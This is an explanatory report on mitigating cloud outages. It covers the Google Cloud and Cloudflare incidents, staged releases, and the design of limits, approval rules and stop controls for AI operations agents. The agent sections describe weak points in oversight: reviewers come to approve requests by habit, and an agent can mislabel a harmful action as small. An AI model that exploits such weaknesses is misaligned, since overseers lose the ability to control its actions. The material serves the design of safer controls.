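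These figures don't show that engineers acted without knowing the cause. Adding capacity addresses a shortage of capacity, and engineers who roll back a release usually suspect that it caused the failure. In *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of 30 incidents, all but one of the mitigations appeared to address the immediate cause. In the exception, responders correctly assumed that a recent deployment was to blame and rolled it back without investigating further. In another incident, engineers noticed that a configuration change coincided with a memory leak. They left the change in place because they couldn't see how it would cause a leak, and spent several more hours investigating. Afterwards they wished they had reversed it, which would have ended the failure and shown them where to look.

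Whether to try a remedy before diagnosing the failure depends on how likely it is to work and how much time is lost if it doesn't. Suppose diagnosis takes 60 minutes, the right remedy then takes ten, and a rollback also takes ten. Responders who diagnose first need 70 minutes. If they try the rollback first and it has a 40% chance of working, they need 52 minutes on average. Trying the rollback first saves time on average whenever its chance of working is above one in seven. But if a failed rollback also adds 30 minutes of cleanup, the chance has to be above 40%.

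### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What responders need to know | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back a release | A recent change is a plausible cause, and the old version works with today's data | It may restore old security flaws or create an untested combination |
| Turn off a feature with a kill switch | Which feature is failing, and whether the rest works without it | The code that runs without the feature may have its own bug |
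| Throttle (limit) incoming requests | Where the overload is, and which requests can wait | It turns away customers, who may retry |
| Shift traffic elsewhere | The destination has spare capacity and doesn't share the fault | The destination may fail too |
| Restore the last known good configuration | When the configuration last worked, and what has changed since | It discards valid recent changes, such as a new server's address |
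| Pause automation | What useful work will also stop | Failed servers stay out of service, and work piles up |

Shifting traffic is risky when there is less spare capacity than there appears to be. If two data centers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, moving all its traffic to the other puts that one at 120%. Having enough capacity doesn't help if both data centers run the same defective code, as Microsoft's gateway servers did in November 2026.

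A rollback may not undo everything a bad release changed. A responder in *Failures and Fixes* correctly suspected a release that had written bad data to a cache. He began to roll it back, but the bad data was still there, so the old version seemed broken too, and he gave up. In another incident, a rollback caused a further failure by producing a combination of settings that nobody had tested.

Restoring an earlier configuration can be safer if the system has saved a complete working copy, as the Azure gateways had in September 2026. Pausing automation may be right when the automation itself is faulty, which is why AWS disabled its DNS automation after the October 2025 outage.

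Responders also make more mistakes when they improvise. One responder in *Failures and Fixes* accidentally deleted around 300 gigabytes of data while trying to speed up a database copy, and some of it was unrecoverable. Responders in the study tested few of their mitigations beforehand. Skipping tests is often reasonable, since an action that might cause an outage does less harm when there already is one, but that is a poor reason to risk data that nobody can recreate.

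### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Google's engineers had a switch that could bypass the code that caused a Google Cloud outage, but full recovery still took hours. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on the outage.

Requests to Google Cloud's services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within their quota. On May 29, Google added new quota checks and released the updated program region by region. The new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the release, so nobody discovered that the code crashed when it read a blank field.

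At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads. Quotas apply worldwide, so the databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers began to investigate within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. Google had included a "red button" that could turn off the new checks. It was ready to send out about 25 minutes into the outage and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. Google doesn't say why the button took 15 minutes to prepare, or whether engineers considered correcting the policy data. A correction could presumably have spread as fast as the error had.

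In the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed to read. Suppose 1,000 copies restart together and the database can serve 50 a second. If they all query it at once, most will time out and try again. If each first waits a random time of up to a minute, only about 17 will query it each second, which the database can handle. Programs usually also wait longer after each failed attempt. Engineers call this combination randomized exponential backoff, and Service Control didn't have it. Google's engineers had to limit the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. The us-central1 region took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, and some Google products took longer.

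Customers had little information during this time. Google's public status page was down too, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata reported problems 42 minutes into the outage, traced them to Google 18 minutes later, and shortly afterward posted that Google had acknowledged them.

### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

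Cloudflare's outage began when engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They were gradually increasing how much of each request Cloudflare's firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They turned the tool off because it didn't support the larger size and had no effect on customers.

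Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to turn off a rule through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) says that the engineers followed the standard procedure and that the company had used the switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. On the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the switch exposed a bug that had existed for years. Websites that used this version and a standard set of firewall rules began to return errors. These websites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

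| Time from the start | Google Cloud | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Responders alerted or at work | Within 2 min | 3 min |
| Remedy ready to send out | About 25 min | 24 min |
| Remedy in place everywhere | Within 40 min | 25 min |
| Service restored | Up to about 2 h 40 min in us-central1, longer for some products | 25 min |

Both companies were ready to act at almost the same time, so faster diagnosis doesn't explain the difference. Cloudflare's remedy then took one minute to reach every server, while Google's took about 15. Cloudflare also had little left to repair, because its software had returned errors for individual requests and traffic flowed correctly as soon as the old setting was restored. Google still had to deal with many restarting programs.

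The system that let Cloudflare undo the change quickly had also spread it worldwide before anyone could notice the errors. Cloudflare had been reviewing the system since its November outage and planned to release configuration changes gradually, with health checks and quick rollback. Releasing changes slowly while keeping reversals fast can limit the damage from a bad change without delaying recovery. But turning something off can trigger a bug, so a kill switch needs testing on every kind of rule it may have to disable.

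### Sending a change to a few customers first

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small share of its traffic and compares the results with the rest before continuing. To compare the harm from different releases, multiply the share of traffic that fails by the number of minutes, which gives the equivalent in minutes of full outage. These examples use invented numbers:

| Release | Time until someone undoes or halts it | Full-outage minutes |
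|---|---|---|
| Everywhere at once | 180 min | 180 |
| Everywhere at once | 10 min | 10 |
| 1% of traffic | 180 min | 1.8 |
| 1% of traffic | 10 min | 0.1 |

Halting the change sooner reduces the harm by a factor of 18, limiting the change to 1% of traffic reduces it by a factor of 100, and doing both reduces it by a factor of 1,800. Neither requires a diagnosis, because software can halt a release when the new version produces more errors than the old one. On the same scale, Cloudflare's December outage was equivalent to about seven minutes of full outage.

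The calculation assumes that the fault appears during the first stage. Google also staged its release in May, but no policy activated the faulty code until the code was in every region. Microsoft's Windows change of July 2026 also passed a gradual rollout, then failed in November.

*Failures and Fixes* reports that tests miss such faults because test systems often have too little traffic, don't run long enough, or never enter the unusual states that occur in a real failure. In one case, new code filled the disks with log messages, but this took longer than the test lasted. In another, a wrong setting caused trouble only when two processes crashed at nearly the same time.

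A rare fault can also go unnoticed in a small sample. If 1% of traffic is 1,000 requests a minute and the fault affects one request in 10,000, a ten-minute stage will contain only one failure on average, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary errors.

These missed faults can account for nearly all of the remaining harm. Suppose a staged release catches nine out of ten bad changes, each after the equivalent of 0.1 minutes of full outage, and the tenth reaches everyone and causes 180 minutes. The average is about 18 minutes per bad change, a tenth of what it would be without stages, but the one missed change causes more than 99% of the total.

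Google says a feature flag, a setting that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have caught its fault before the code reached customers. That would work only if someone tried the kind of policy that triggered the crash while the flag was on for those projects. Google has also promised to spread policy data in stages, which would have limited the damage even if nobody had thought of blank fields. But releasing changes in stages delays them. A company that takes six hours to release a security fix leaves its last customers exposed for six hours, and quotas that differ between regions may let some customers exceed their limits.

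### Limiting what an agent can do

Similar limits can apply to an operations agent. Cloudflare's clean-up job of February 2026, which was ordinary software rather than an agent, withdrew about 1,100 prefixes in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute. With a limit of one a minute, it would have withdrawn about 50 by the time an engineer stopped it. The limit would hardly have slowed normal clean-up if customers usually give up only a few prefixes a day. An agent that has to add 200 servers during a traffic surge needs a looser limit, so it makes sense to restrict deletions more tightly than additions.

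*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes limiting agents to a fixed list of actions, such as restarting a service, moving its traffic away first, or adding copies of it. This also rules out any unusual remedy that an incident might require. In 15 tests on a hotel-booking application, the agents' actions caused no harm, but an agent that caused harm 18% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 15. The operations agent Stratus has more freedom. It can undo an action and try something else, but only if there is a saved copy of the earlier state. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than live services.

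Many actions are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Restoring the earlier state can also destroy later work. Suppose an agent edits a file and a colleague then corrects another paragraph. If the agent restores the copy it saved before its edit, the colleague's correction is lost.

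Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115, or 57%, in the most restrictive of five classes, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders. These ratings are uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter.

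An agent may not know whether its action worked. *UndoBench* (2026) tests what agents do when a change takes effect but the connection fails before they receive confirmation. An agent that assumes failure and tries again could page an engineer twice or, more seriously, allocate a bank's dividend twice. Some tasks include a protection against duplicates, such as a unique number for each request that lets the receiving system ignore a repeat.

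### Approval and its limits

A company can require a person's approval before an agent acts, but frequent requests take time and lead people to stop reading them. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval rule to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing test tasks. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. It would have flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have flagged 18 of the 29, with almost as many requests. The study counted requests but didn't measure how people respond to them, and the tasks weren't cloud operations.

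At that rate, an agent that does 200 tasks a day would make about 315 requests. An engineer who spends 30 seconds on each would need more than two and a half hours a day to review them. If one request in 5,000 is harmful, the engineer will see one about every 16 days. By then they will have approved thousands of harmless requests, and they may well approve the harmful one too.

People are more likely to stay attentive if the agent asks only about actions that are large or hard to undo. If those make up 5% of the total, the engineer gets about 16 requests a day and can spend ten minutes on each in the same total time. The company then has to accept some small mistakes that the agent makes without asking. It also needs good estimates of each action's size, because the agent may mislabel a harmful action as small.

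Approval also delays useful remedies. If an agent finds the right remedy at 3 a.m. and needs eight minutes to wake someone, customers wait eight more minutes. A company could approve some remedies in advance, such as limiting traffic by up to 20% for up to ten minutes, and have the agent call a person to approve anything beyond that.

### A stop control that works during an outage

Emergency tools often depend on the system they are supposed to rescue. In Azure's West US outage, the automatic rollback couldn't reach the devices it needed to restore. One company in *Failures and Fixes* had a recovery process that worked "really well" only while its service was online. Another found during an incident that it had no recent backup. The backups had been failing for some time, but nobody had received the warnings because the email alerts were misconfigured.

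A stop control for an agent therefore needs its own network path and login, and it needs to be tested regularly. It should also work without the agent's cooperation. If every action passes through a separate program, that program can block commands even when the agent keeps sending them.

Overseers can make the control more reliable by giving the agent permission for only five minutes at a time. If they don't renew it, or if the control breaks, the agent stops. But this can also stop a useful agent during an outage, much as AWS's expired leases blocked new machines in October 2025.

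Stopping automation can do serious harm if the automation is keeping the service running. In the online shop, each replacement server took payments for a few minutes before it failed. If someone had paused the replacements, customers would soon have been unable to pay. Stopping automation partway through a task can also do harm. An agent moving a database may have shut down the old copy but not yet started the new one, so stopping it immediately would leave customers with neither.

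A single switch for everything is useful as a last resort, but overseers also need narrower controls, such as one that blocks new releases and deletions while health checks and server replacements continue. For each type of automation, a team can decide in advance whether a stop should take effect immediately, after the current step, or only once a person has taken over. The team should then practice the stop on a quiet day, because that is the easiest way to discover what else depends on the automation.

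### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to provide a stop control, but it will probably not cover most operations agents. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the human oversight rule, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Their providers must enable the people overseeing them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

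- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement matters because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. But Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system and doesn't specifically require the stop control to work when the main infrastructure is down.

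These duties were due to apply to AI in critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, says systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2, 2030.

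The briefing lists three conditions that make such a system high-risk. It must be a safety component that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, its purpose must concern running critical infrastructure, and the organization using it must have official "critical entity" status. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud data center is high-risk, but AI that manages trouble tickets, optimizes a network or predicts its load is not.

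By that reasoning, the rule would usually not cover an agent that restarts servers or changes DNS records, even if the agent's mistakes could take thousands of websites offline, but it could cover one that also controlled a data center's fire protection. The guidelines were still a draft when the law firm described them, so what the rule covers may change.
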